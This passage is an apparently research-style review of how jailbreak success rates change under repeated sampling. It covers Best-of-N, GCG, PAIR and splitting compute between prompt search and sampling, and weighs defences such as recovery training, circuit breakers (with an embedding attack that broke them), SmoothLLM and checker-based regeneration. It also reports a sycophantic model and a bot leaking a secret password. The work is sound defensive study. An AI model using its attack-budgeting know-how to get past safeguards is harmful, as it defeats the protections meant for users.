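An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a program misidentifies it. Early adversarial examples that fooled a program on screen often stopped working when someone printed them and photographed them from another angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this by including random changes, such as different viewing angles, in the search for an alteration that fools the program. They call the method expectation over transformation.

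Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and t a random transformation such as a rotation, a change of lighting or some camera noise. The method looks for the x′ that maximises

E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

E means the average over random transformations, P is the probability that the program assigns to the chosen wrong label, and d measures how different the two images look. The constant λ sets how heavily the method penalises visible changes. At each step, the search draws a new batch of transformations, finds a small change to the image that would raise the average, and makes it. An alteration that works from only one angle raises the average only a little.

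Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves, favours alterations that work consistently across angles. Suppose one alteration gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95 from one angle and 0.01 from another, while a second gives it 0.45 from both. The first has a slightly higher average probability (0.48 against 0.45) but a much lower average logarithm (−2.33 against −0.80), because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero.

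Athalye and colleagues scored each result by the share of random transformations under which the program gave the target label. This share is the success probability p, except that the randomness is in the input instead of the response.

| Test | Cases | Random views of each | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% |
| Simulated 3D objects | 200 | 100 | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 photos | 82% |
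| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 photos | 59% |

The program recognised the turtle in only 2 of the 100 photos and the baseball in 10. In the rest, it gave a wrong label.

They also guarded against results that succeeded by chance. For each simulated object, they tried four values of λ and tested the results on 100 random views that the search hadn't used. They kept the result with the smallest λ that still worked on at least 90% of these views, then measured its success rate on another random sample. The average of 83.4% is below 90%, presumably because none of the four values reached the threshold for some objects. The paper reports a long tail of objects with low success.

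Athalye and colleagues say that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen set of transformations. A wider set generally needs a more visible alteration, and if the set is too wide, no alteration will work. Similarly, a language-model prompt tuned at one temperature with one set of standing instructions may work on most samples under those conditions but on few under others. A tester should therefore average over the conditions in which people will use the model.

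Athalye and colleagues also point out that random changes to the input aren't a secure defence by themselves, because an attacker can include the same changes in the search. The same should be true of other fixes that rely on unpredictability. For example, a fix that randomly rewords each request will break prompts that depend on exact wording, but an attacker can look for a prompt that still works after most rewordings.

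### The case against fixed answers

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that developers shouldn't make fixed answers the default aim. They claim that testing a model on one fixed response per prompt misleads in four ways:

- Models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt fail when someone rewords it.
- Abilities that emerge as models get larger don't show up.
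- Reasoning methods that compare several attempts get worse.
- Rare harmful responses stay hidden until someone draws many samples.

The point about abilities fits the two-token example, where p rose from 3.8% to 38% with no change under greedy decoding. But greedy decoding can also exaggerate a change when two tokens are nearly tied, as the same example shows. The point about rare responses is sound, and the tree search by Lin and colleagues supports it.

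The argument's weakness is that it mainly counts against greedy decoding and single-response tests, not against repeatable computation, which a tester can combine with sampling. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from rounding noise, and they accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and some audits. They would prefer developers to aim for "distributional reproducibility", where individual responses can differ but harmful ones appear at the same rate in every run. A tester needs this to compare p before and after a fix, and removing rounding noise makes it easier to achieve.

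Variety can also come from the prompt. Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N at temperature zero, so nearly all the variation came from random changes to the wording. With 10,000 attempts per text request, the success rate was only 0.7 points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repeating the unchanged request 500 times at temperature zero raised the success rate very little. A tester limited to greedy decoding can therefore still get a graded score by rewording the prompt many times, much as Athalye and colleagues did with rotated images. That score measures how sensitive the model is to wording, not the chance that one particular prompt draws a harmful response.

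Joshi and colleagues add that fixed answers help attackers, because an exploit that works once will keep working. Fixed answers also help developers, who can reproduce the failure and check that a patch has removed it. Randomness gives little protection against an attacker who can retry, since a prompt with p = 0.3 needs only about three attempts on average to succeed. It protects more when the attacker gets a single try.

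Commercial models differ in how much their responses still vary at temperature zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and colleagues recommend greedy decoding as a control, alongside repeated sampling at the settings people normally use.

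## Should a robustness test look for reliable jailbreaks or rare ones?

Researchers disagree about whether testing one response per prompt overstates or understates how well attacks work. Some say it overstates it, because many prompts that work once fail when repeated. Others say it understates it, because a model that refuses once may comply on the fiftieth try, and an attacker needs only one answer.

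Monteuuis and colleagues hold the first view, and the best evidence for it comes from the Best-of-N retests, in which most repeat attempts failed.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report the most striking numbers for the opposite view in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (a different paper from Angell's study of how jailbreaks transfer between models). They sent 313 harmful requests, with no attack added, to five open models. They drew one response to each request with greedy decoding, then 10,000 at temperature 1.

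| Model | Harmful on one greedy response | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled all these responses, and with 10,000 draws per request, even a very accurate judge can inflate the failure rate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would report a failure on 63% of requests that the model always refused. Its error rate on Olmo must have been lower, because the 17.9% reported for that model implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 responses if errors were spread evenly. But the judge's error rate may differ between models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

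### How both views can be right

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attack prompts once each, and every prompt has a probability p = 0.3 of producing a harmful response. About 300 will succeed. If the tester resends those 300, only about 90 will work again. If the tester gives the 700 failures nine more tries each, about 670 will produce a harmful response at least once, so most of the recorded failures weren't safe.

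The measured 30% is a good estimate of the mean rate, but it overstates how many prompts work twice in a row (9%) and understates how many work at least once in ten tries (97%). The two camps are therefore both right about the different quantities they estimate.

A tester who wants reliable jailbreaks should sample new responses to the same prompt, repeat this for each prompt, and report how many prompts produce a jailbreak in most of their responses. This suits cases where an attacker gets only one try, or where developers need a failure that colleagues can reproduce.

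Testing for rare jailbreaks is appropriate when attackers can retry. The tester should set a budget of k attempts, report the any-of-k rate (how often at least one of the k attempts succeeds), and have a person read the responses that the judge flags.

A tester can look for both reliable and rare jailbreaks with one set of responses. If the tester draws 50 responses to each prompt and records how many were harmful, the counts show which prompts worked most of the time and which worked only once. Recording only whether any response was harmful loses that distinction.

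### Dividing a fixed budget

An attacker who wants a single harmful answer can improve the prompt or try the current one more times. Comparisons between attacks often mix up the two. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a fast attack called LIAR succeeded on 33% of requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with 100, averaged over six models. GCG, the slow automated search, succeeded on 86% with one. Beetham and colleagues argue that comparing 100 LIAR attempts with one GCG attempt is practical, because GCG takes about 15 minutes to write a prompt and LIAR takes less than a tenth of a second.

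That is reasonable for an attacker who spends most of their time writing prompts. But the times leave out how long the target model takes to respond, and someone or something has to check 100 responses to find the harmful one. The comparison also allows GCG's prompt only one try.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, make the trade-off explicit. (Beyer also led the study of how conversation formats and precision affect GCG. The ICLR conference published this later paper in 2026.) They treat an attack as T steps of improving a prompt plus N sampled responses, within a fixed budget B:

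T × (cost of one step) + N × (cost of one response) ≤ B

One step of improving the prompt takes as many arithmetic operations as generating 35 to 392 responses of 256 tokens, depending on the attack. A GCG step takes as many as about 92 responses, so the full run of 250 steps is equivalent to about 23,000. GCG normally uses all of that computation to improve the prompt and then samples one response. Sampling 50 would add about 0.2% to the total.

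They ran five automated attacks on four open models, using the first 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step, sampled many responses to each one at temperature 0.7, and had a model called StrongREJECT score the responses for harm from 0 to 1, counting scores above 0.5 as successes. They saved more than five billion tokens of text, so they could work out what any division of the budget would have achieved without having to run the attacks again.

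With total computation held fixed, shifting some of it from improving the prompt to sampling responses raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. An attack that sampled more responses could match the usual success rate with up to 100 times less computation, because it could stop improving the prompt much earlier. The most efficient number of responses for matching that rate was about 100 to 200. For higher success rates, it was usually close to 500, the largest number tested, so the best number may be higher.

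The gain came mainly from drawing more responses. It made little difference whether they all came from the final prompt or were spread over the prompts from earlier steps.

Two of the four models have extra defences against jailbreaks. The table shows the results for the two that don't.

| Attack | Gemma 3 1B, one response | Gemma 3 1B, any of 50 | Llama 3.1 8B, one response | Llama 3.1 8B, any of 50 |
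|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% | 96% | 71% | 96% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 84% | 37% | 68% |
| GCG | 25% | 73% | 32% | 65% |
| PAIR | 18% | 44% | 12% | 36% |
| BEAST | 9% | 27% | 21% | 52% |

The one-response success rates are low because testing stops after one response, not because of greedy decoding. Across all the experiments, jailbreaks succeeded in 16.4% of single greedy responses and 14.1% of single random ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

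Repeating the unchanged requests produces some of these gains without an attack. On Llama 3.1 8B at the same temperature, 12% of the unchanged requests succeeded with one response, 31% with ten and 44% with 100. PAIR's 36% with 50 responses is no better. On Gemma, repetition reached 19% with ten responses and 32% with 100, so BEAST's 27% is no better either. PAIR did beat repetition on Gemma, and BEAST did on Llama. These results support the advice from Chouldechova and colleagues to give the unchanged request the same number of attempts as the attack.

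### Which model is safer?

Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one response per prompt (25% against 32%) but less safe with 50 (73% against 65%). Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to give rare but severely harmful responses. More of Gemma's prompts have a small chance of success (p), so the attack usually fails on them with one response but usually succeeds at least once in 50.

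With 100 requests per model, gaps of seven or eight points could easily be luck, but other results in the paper give the reversal some support. In a separate GCG comparison, Gemma is at 20% and Llama at 37% with one response, then 87% and 79% with 50. Under REINFORCE-GCG, the two models tie with one response, and Gemma is 16 points worse with 50. PAIR and BEAST show no reversal, because Gemma does worse at both response counts under PAIR and Llama does worse at both under BEAST.

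Angell and colleagues found a similar change in ranking without any attack. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

When the two models' curves cross, which one is safer depends on how many attempts an attacker makes, so a buyer choosing between them needs to know how many attempts are likely.

### Fewer refusals, but equally harmful answers

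The success probability of a prompt is the product of two others:

p = P(model complies) × P(answer is harmful, given that it complies)

"Complies" here means only that the model doesn't refuse, so its answer can still be vague, incomplete or off topic. Beyer and colleagues found that the harm scores fell into roughly three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but unhelpful answers at about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5.

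As GCG improved its prompts against Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused less often, which raised the first probability in the formula. The second probability, the share of compliant answers that were harmful, hardly changed.

Suppose that 40% of compliant answers to a request are harmful, and that an attack raises the compliance rate from 5% to 50%. Then p, the chance that a response is harmful, rises from 2% to 20%. A tester who counted non-refusals would report 50% instead. Even if the attack eliminated every refusal, p would only reach 40%, so the prompt would still fail more often than it worked. But an attacker who drew 50 independent responses at a rate of 20% or 40% would almost certainly get a harmful one.

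REINFORCE-GCG showed the same pattern, which is odd because that attack aims directly at harmful answers. Beyer and colleagues first suspected a mismatch between the judge inside the attack and the one that scored the results. They reran the attack with StrongREJECT in both roles and got similar curves, and they leave the cause open. A changing mix of requests might explain the pattern. If the shares pool all 100 requests, those that start to get answers late in the search may be the ones where good answers are hardest to obtain. They would then lower the average even while individual prompts improved.

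Some of the searches barely improved their prompts. AutoDAN's later prompts were no better than its first on the two undefended models, where its starting text already worked very well. BEAST's prompts didn't improve on Gemma, which fits with BEAST doing no better than plain repetition there.

### What the search aims at

Most automated attacks look for a prompt that makes one fixed opening likely, usually a sentence in which the model agrees to help. The probability of that opening is easy to measure, but a model can begin by agreeing and then say nothing harmful. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a GCG prompt gave the chosen opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model completed the response harmlessly.

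Geisler and colleagues instead try to maximise average harm. They use the sum that defines p, but a judge scores each response from 0 to 1 rather than labelling it harmful or not. If the score equals the probability that the response is harmful, the sum still equals p. Any harmful response counts towards the sum, however it begins. Their search can't compute the sum, so at each step it makes a rough estimate from at most four responses, some of them chosen rather than drawn at random.

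On 200 HarmBench requests, changing GCG's objective to account for the whole output distribution raised its success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. But Geisler and colleagues scored only one greedy response per request, so the results don't show how many of the prompts would work on most samples.

The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so the search may have exploited that judge's mistakes. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, which used a different final judge, the advantage over GCG was smaller: 37% against 32% on Llama 3.1 8B with one response, and 37% against 25% on Gemma 3 1B. Those tests also used a newer Llama and half as many steps, so the change of judge may not fully explain the difference. Each step of the search took about four times as much compute as a GCG step.

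Beyer and colleagues tried a third aim, making the start of the response as varied as possible. The search only spreads out the probabilities, without rewarding harm or any particular opening. The hope is that some of the newly likely responses will be harmful. The table compares this aim with the fixed opening, with GCG run for 250 steps in both cases.

| Model | Aim | One response | Any of 50 |
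|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Fixed opening | 20% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Spread | 6% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed opening | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Spread | 29% | 84% |

Aiming at spread performs poorly on both models when tested with one response. With 50 responses, it does slightly worse than the fixed opening on Gemma and slightly better on Llama. It also works faster, reaching 64% on Llama with 50 responses after five steps, compared with 46% for the fixed opening. A researcher who tested with single responses would have dropped it, which would have been the right choice if the goal was a reliable jailbreak.

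### How far the results reach

The four main models have between one and eight billion parameters and come from the Gemma and Llama families. More sampling also helped in a small check with BEAST and PAIR on Llama 3.1 70B. These experiments don't test a current flagship model, or the filters and account bans that an attacker on a commercial service would face. Because of those defenses, the share of compute used by 500 harmful requests may greatly understate how hard they are to send.

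The results also depend mostly on one judge, StrongREJECT. Two people labelled 400 of the responses it had flagged. They agreed that 59% of the single greedy responses were harmful. Where only one of a request's many responses had been flagged, they agreed that it was harmful in 54% of cases, so a lone flag is only slightly more likely than not to be correct.

Beyer and colleagues corrected their success rates for these false alarms. GCG's any-of-50 rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 65% to 62%, because most successful requests had several flagged responses and at least one of those flags was probably correct. The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes on one request are independent. If the judge misclassifies a certain kind of answer every time, ten flagged answers of that kind are no stronger evidence of a jailbreak than one.

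The arithmetic of the correction is also unclear. The paper describes multiplying the one-response rates by 59%, which would lower GCG's rate on Llama from 32% to 19%. But it reports 25%, and most of its other corrected one-response rates are also close to 79% of the originals.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are real failures or incoherent text that gets past the judge. They found some of each when they read the responses.

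## What makes an alignment fix hold across many samples?

Although an attack prompt that fails one time in five is still a reliable jailbreak, an alignment fix with the same failure rate is nearly useless, because anyone who gets a refusal can ask again.

Suppose a prompt has p = 10% and a fix lowers it to 1%. The fix has removed 90% of the harmful responses, which is a large improvement for ordinary users who ask once. But someone who sends the prompt 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response. To keep that chance below a limit r over k attempts, the developer needs a residual failure rate of at most

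p = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/k)

which is close to r/k when r is small. For a 5% limit over 100 attempts, p has to be about 0.05%. Over 10,000 attempts, the budget that Hughes and colleagues used for Best-of-N, it has to be about one in 200,000.

| p after the fix | Chance of a harmful response in 100 attempts | Harmful responses per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 10,000 |
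| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 100 |

When p is small, dividing it by ten means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps if each attempt is slow, expensive or risky, but a script can usually make the extra attempts.

The table assumes that every prompt has the same p. If a fix instead leaves 1% of prompts failing every time and the rest never failing, as with attack B in the earlier example, the mean rate is still 1%, but the any-of-100 rate is 1% rather than 63%.

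### Refusals that last beyond the opening

Standard refusal training shows a model examples of refusals, or rewards it for refusing. As the two-token example showed, this can make a harmful answer rare just by making its opening words rare. Qi and colleagues split the probability of a particular harmful response into two parts:

P(response) = P(first token) × P(rest of the response, given the first token)

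Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor and leaving the second near 1.

They give two reasons why refusal training does little beyond the opening. First, people who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Second, when training rewards or penalises the model's own responses, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what it writes after one.

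Their fix was to train on those missing cases. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse from the start. The other half of the time, they started the response with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep it useful. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

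| Attack | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |

In the two-token example, 4.7% of responses at temperature 1 open with "Here", and 80% of those are harmful. If recovery training cut that 80% to 5%, p would fall from 3.8% to about 0.24%, and the any-of-100 rate would fall from 98% to 21%. That is a big improvement even though the bad opening would be just as common, but 21% is still well above a 5% limit.

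The real results follow the same pattern. The training worked best when the attacker supplied a harmful opening, which is the case the model was trained on. It only halved the success rate of GCG, which searches for a prompt suffix that makes the model comply.

Other training methods also affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard preference training, which shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. Over 200 unsafe responses, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, averaged across three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, mean suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard training. The paper credits this stronger suppression for the staged models' better resistance to supplied openings. However, it measured suppression only on fixed unsafe texts,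 and a model could make those texts very unlikely while still being able to give many other harmful answers.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model often has internal signs that a response is harmful even as the model keeps writing it. Chat software uses special markers to show where the assistant's turn begins. When the researchers inserted such a marker in the middle of a response, the model's internal state at the marker separated harmful text from harmless text much more clearly than its state at the last ordinary token. The separation grew as the response got longer. A developer could use this signal to stop a harmful response that the model did not refuse at the start.

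Refusal training can also weaken after release, when customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six small updates. Even fine-tuning on a harmless summarization dataset raised it to 23.4%. Penalising large changes to the first five tokens during this summarization training kept the rate to 3.2%, and the model summarized nearly as well. A developer who measures p before fine-tuning should therefore measure it again afterwards.

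### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to damage a model's ability to finish a harmful answer, rather than teach it to refuse. As a model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Their method, representation rerouting, changes the model so that its representations of harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while its representations of ordinary text stay the same.

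The training minimises a sum of two penalties. For harmful text, the penalty is

max(0, cosine similarity between the old and new representations)

For harmful text, the penalty is based on cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It reaches zero when the old and new representations are at right angles. For ordinary text, the penalty is the distance between the old and new representations. Training starts with most of the weight on the harmful text and gradually shifts it to the ordinary text.

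A model that refuses well rarely enters a harmful state, so the researchers also had to get past its refusals during training. To do this, they removed the harmful requests and kept only the harmful answers. If the method works, an unusual opening token leads to incoherent text or a refusal, whatever attack produced the token.

On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate over ten conditions (nine attacks and one test with no attack) fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The success rate with a supplied harmful opening fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on general ability tests barely changed.

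The results for a similar model, Mistral 7B, also include a comparison with adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse prompts made by a particular attack, in this case GCG.

| Attack | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Supplied harmful opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
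| Average over ten conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

Adversarial training did slightly better against GCG, the attack used in training, but much worse against the others, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have chosen the weaker fix.

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested both kinds of fix with repeated attempts. They sent 25 randomly altered versions of each of 450 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the share of compliant responses passed a threshold set to limit judge errors. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate on Mistral 7B by 55.9 percentage points on average. The reduction on Llama 3 8B was much smaller, probably because that model already refused more often.

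The adversarially trained model had learned to resist GCG's strings of 20 extra tokens. Vega and colleagues found that it also resisted longer random strings but began to lose that protection with shorter ones. As the random strings got longer, it also refused more harmless questions, often with the stock refusal from its training. The researchers suspect that it had partly learned to refuse anything with gibberish attached. Someone who tested only harmful prompts would mistake refusals triggered by gibberish for safety.

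The strongest evidence against circuit breakers comes from attacks that require access to the model's weights. An attacker with this access can directly adjust the numbers that represent the input tokens instead of writing text. Zou and colleagues tested such an attack, which they called unrealistically strong, and reported a 9.6% success rate on Llama 3 8B. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to an attack of this type and reached 100%. The training had therefore made harmful answers harder to reach but had not removed the model's ability to produce them. The result doesn't show that an attack written in ordinary text would do as well. It matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

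### From one response to fifty

Beyer and colleagues' study of sampling included a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B and the recovery-trained Llama 2 7B. They attacked both with GCG, using the same two aims as on the undefended models, a fixed opening and spread.

| Model | Aim of the search | One response, 250 steps | Any of 50, 250 steps | Any of 50, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Fixed opening | 2% | 11% | 7% |
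| Circuit breakers | Spread | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| Recovery training | Fixed opening | 4% | 52% | 4% |
| Recovery training | Spread | 1% | 55% | 5% |

The two defences look about equally good with one response per request, but with 50 responses per request, the recovery-trained model fails on about half of the requests and the circuit-breaker model on about a tenth.

If p were the same for every request, the any-of-50 rate would be 87% at p = 4% and 64% at p = 2%. Both measured rates are lower, so p must vary between requests, and it seems to vary most with circuit breakers. Their failures look concentrated on a few requests, while recovery training leaves a small chance of failure on many. But the one-response rates come from only two and four successes out of 100, so the real averages could easily be half or double these values.

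The last column shows that recovery training did help. After five search steps, even 50 responses broke only 4% or 5% of the requests. Breaking half of them took both a long search and repeated sampling.

Beyer and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recover only from the kind of harmful opening in its training examples, all of which came from one adversarially trained model. A search that tries many different first tokens will often produce an opening unlike those examples. Unfamiliar first tokens may be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it, because the fixed opening did almost as well with 50 responses.

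The comparison has another gap. The two defences protect different models, and the study didn't attack the undefended version of either. Part of the difference could come from Llama 3 rather than from the circuit breakers. (Schwinn is also an author of this study, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier criticism.)

### Training against the worst draw

Ordinary reward training aims to raise the average reward of a response, but an attacker who can retry keeps the worst of N responses, whatever the average. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this selection during training.

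They begin by ranking each response against 100 responses that the original model gives to the same prompt. Let u be the share that it beats, so that u is 0 for the worst response and 1 for the best. If someone draws N responses and keeps the worst, a response with rank u becomes

N · (1 − u)^(N−1)

times as likely to be the one they keep as it was to come up in a single draw. For N = 4, the factor is 4 for the worst response and 0.5 for a middling one. For N = 100, it is 100 for the worst and practically zero for anything near the middle.

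They then train the model on a transformed reward. The version that worked best for this purpose was −e^(−10u).

| Rank of the response (u) | Transformed reward |
|---|---|
| 0 (worst) | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 (middling) | −0.007 |
| 1 (best) | −0.00005 |

Replacing a response at the bottom with one at the 10% mark gains 0.63, while replacing a middling response with the best possible one gains less than 0.01. The training therefore acts almost entirely on the bad end of the output distribution.

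The test of this method used PaLM 2, an older Google model, and a public set of conversations about harmful topics. Another model compared the worst of four responses from the trained model with the worst of four from the original and chose the better one. The trained model beat the original up to 5% more often than models trained with the best competing methods did.

That result supports the idea, but it doesn't show how often the trained model still fails. If the original model's worst response contains complete instructions for something dangerous and the trained model's worst contains half of them, the trained model wins the comparison even though both responses are harmful. The scoring model's scores also matched human preferences only about 77% of the time on this dataset.

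Four draws is also a small sample. The worst of four responses falls among the worst 1% only 4% of the time, compared with 63% for the worst of 100. A larger N would focus training on rarer, worse responses, but a harmful response that appears once in 10,000 draws will still rarely come up during training, so the model will rarely be penalized for it. Qi and colleagues' point about unseen harmful openings applies here too. To train against very rare failures, a developer has to provoke them deliberately, whether by supplying openings, as in recovery training, or by searching.

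### Narrowing the output distribution

A developer could also make a model's responses to risky prompts less varied. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) develops this approach for unlearning, or training a model to forget particular information.

The researchers first showed that existing unlearning methods leave the information in less likely responses. One model had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books and leaked nothing under greedy decoding. When they sampled its responses, they couldn't rule out a leak rate above 10% for 38% of the questions.

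Their fix adds a penalty for entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. The training objective to minimise is

unlearning loss + λ_f · (entropy on questions to forget) + λ_r · (entropy on other questions)

where λ_f is positive and λ_r is slightly negative. Training therefore narrows the distribution for the questions the model should forget and keeps its other answers varied. They also switch to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in its top tokens passes a threshold.

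A stronger entropy penalty brought the variation in leaked information close to zero on questions about invented authors. The detailed tests used 1,024 sampled responses per question. Answers to unrelated questions stayed diverse, and the researchers saw no clear loss of general ability.

They didn't test the fix against jailbreaks, and it may make some of them succeed more often. Narrowing the distribution makes the most likely response more likely, which is safe only if that response is a refusal. In the two-token example, suppose an attack raises the score of "Here" to 2.9, just below the 3 for "I". Sampling at temperature 1 gives p = 38%, and switching to greedy decoding lowers p to zero. If the attack raises the score to 3.1 instead, the switch raises p from 42% to 80%. The fix would remove rare failures on most prompts but make an attack that works some of the time more reliable.

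### Voting on several answers

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes randomly altered copies of a request, gets a response to each, and uses the majority result. An attack that depends on exact wording should fail on most of the copies.

The effect of the vote depends on q, the chance that one altered copy leads to a harmful response. With 11 copies, a harmful majority means at least six harmful responses. If the responses are independent, the chances of a harmful majority are as follows.

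| Chance for one copy (q) | Chance of a harmful majority out of 11 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 99% |

Voting makes rare failures much rarer, but it also makes common failures more common, so it would help the attacker at q = 80%. At q = 10%, it would keep the any-of-100 rate below 3%, but it would require 11 responses for every request.

This suits it to prompts that succeeded by chance, such as most of those that Best-of-N finds. It is a poor defense against an attack that works on most samples, and an attacker can search for a prompt that still works after the random changes, as Athalye and colleagues pointed out for images.

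Without the vote, random changes could make jailbreaks more likely to succeed, because a system that altered each request and returned the answer would give an attacker a new variant on every attempt. Vega and colleagues used random changes as an attack. With 25 variants per request and greedy decoding, they raised success rates on several safety-trained models by up to 11 to 21 percentage points.

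### Checking an answer and trying again

A model can also generate a response, have other models check it, and discard it if too few approve. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call this repeated checking with regeneration. Each of n checkers votes on the response, and the system generates a new one until at least k approve. (Here k is the number of votes, not of attempts.)

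Let b be the share of bad responses before checking, and a the chance that one checker approves a given response. The chance that it passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) · a^i · (1 − a)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

Bad responses have a lower a than good ones, so they pass less often. Among the responses that users finally see, the share of bad ones is

b · P(bad passes) / [b · P(bad passes) + (1 − b) · P(good passes)]

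They tried it on two tasks. In the first, which had no attacker, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and then a scripted user insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model gave an incorrect final answer 62 times out of 100. This is a case of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In the second, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from someone using an attack prompt, and it leaked the password in 11 of 50 responses.

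| Task | Failures without checking | Failures among 1,000 approved responses |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a wrong correction | 62% | 15.6% |
| Keeping a password secret | 22% | 3.2% |

For the sycophancy task, the mean error rate is the right measure because a user who wants the right answer has no reason to keep trying for a wrong one. The checks removed about three-quarters of the errors on this task, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. An attacker trying to get the password can retry, and at a 3.2% success rate per attempt, 100 attempts would still give them a 96% chance of getting it.

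Watts and Sokol report using six checkers and requiring four approvals, but their numbers don't fit that threshold. On the maths task, checkers approved 20.6% of the bad responses and 72.9% of the good ones. With these rates, the formula predicts 3.7% bad answers if four approvals are required and 15.5% if three are. Watts and Sokol give 15.5% as their prediction, and they measured a rate close to it. Their password prediction also matches three approvals. The experiment therefore probably used a looser threshold than they describe, and the stricter one might have worked considerably better.

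They extend their estimates to a failure rate of one in a trillion, which would take 109 times the normal compute for the maths task and 160 times for the password. Their proof that the failure rate can fall this low requires checkers to approve some safe response more often than every unsafe one, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this. If one response in 1,000 were harmful but looked just as good to the checkers as the safe ones, no number of checkers would bring the failure rate below 0.1%. A sample of 50 responses, like the one used for the password estimate, would miss such a response 95% of the time.

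The loop is also weak against reliable jailbreaks. Suppose an attack makes 99% of the bot's responses bad, and the checkers perform as they did on the password task, with three approvals needed. Each bad response has only an 8% chance of passing, but the system keeps generating responses until one passes. Because good responses are so rare, 89% of the answers it releases are bad. If it instead gave a standard refusal after the first rejected response, the attacker would succeed only 8% of the time. Regeneration is useful when most responses are good, but a developer should limit it when they aren't.

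### Is any remaining probability too much?

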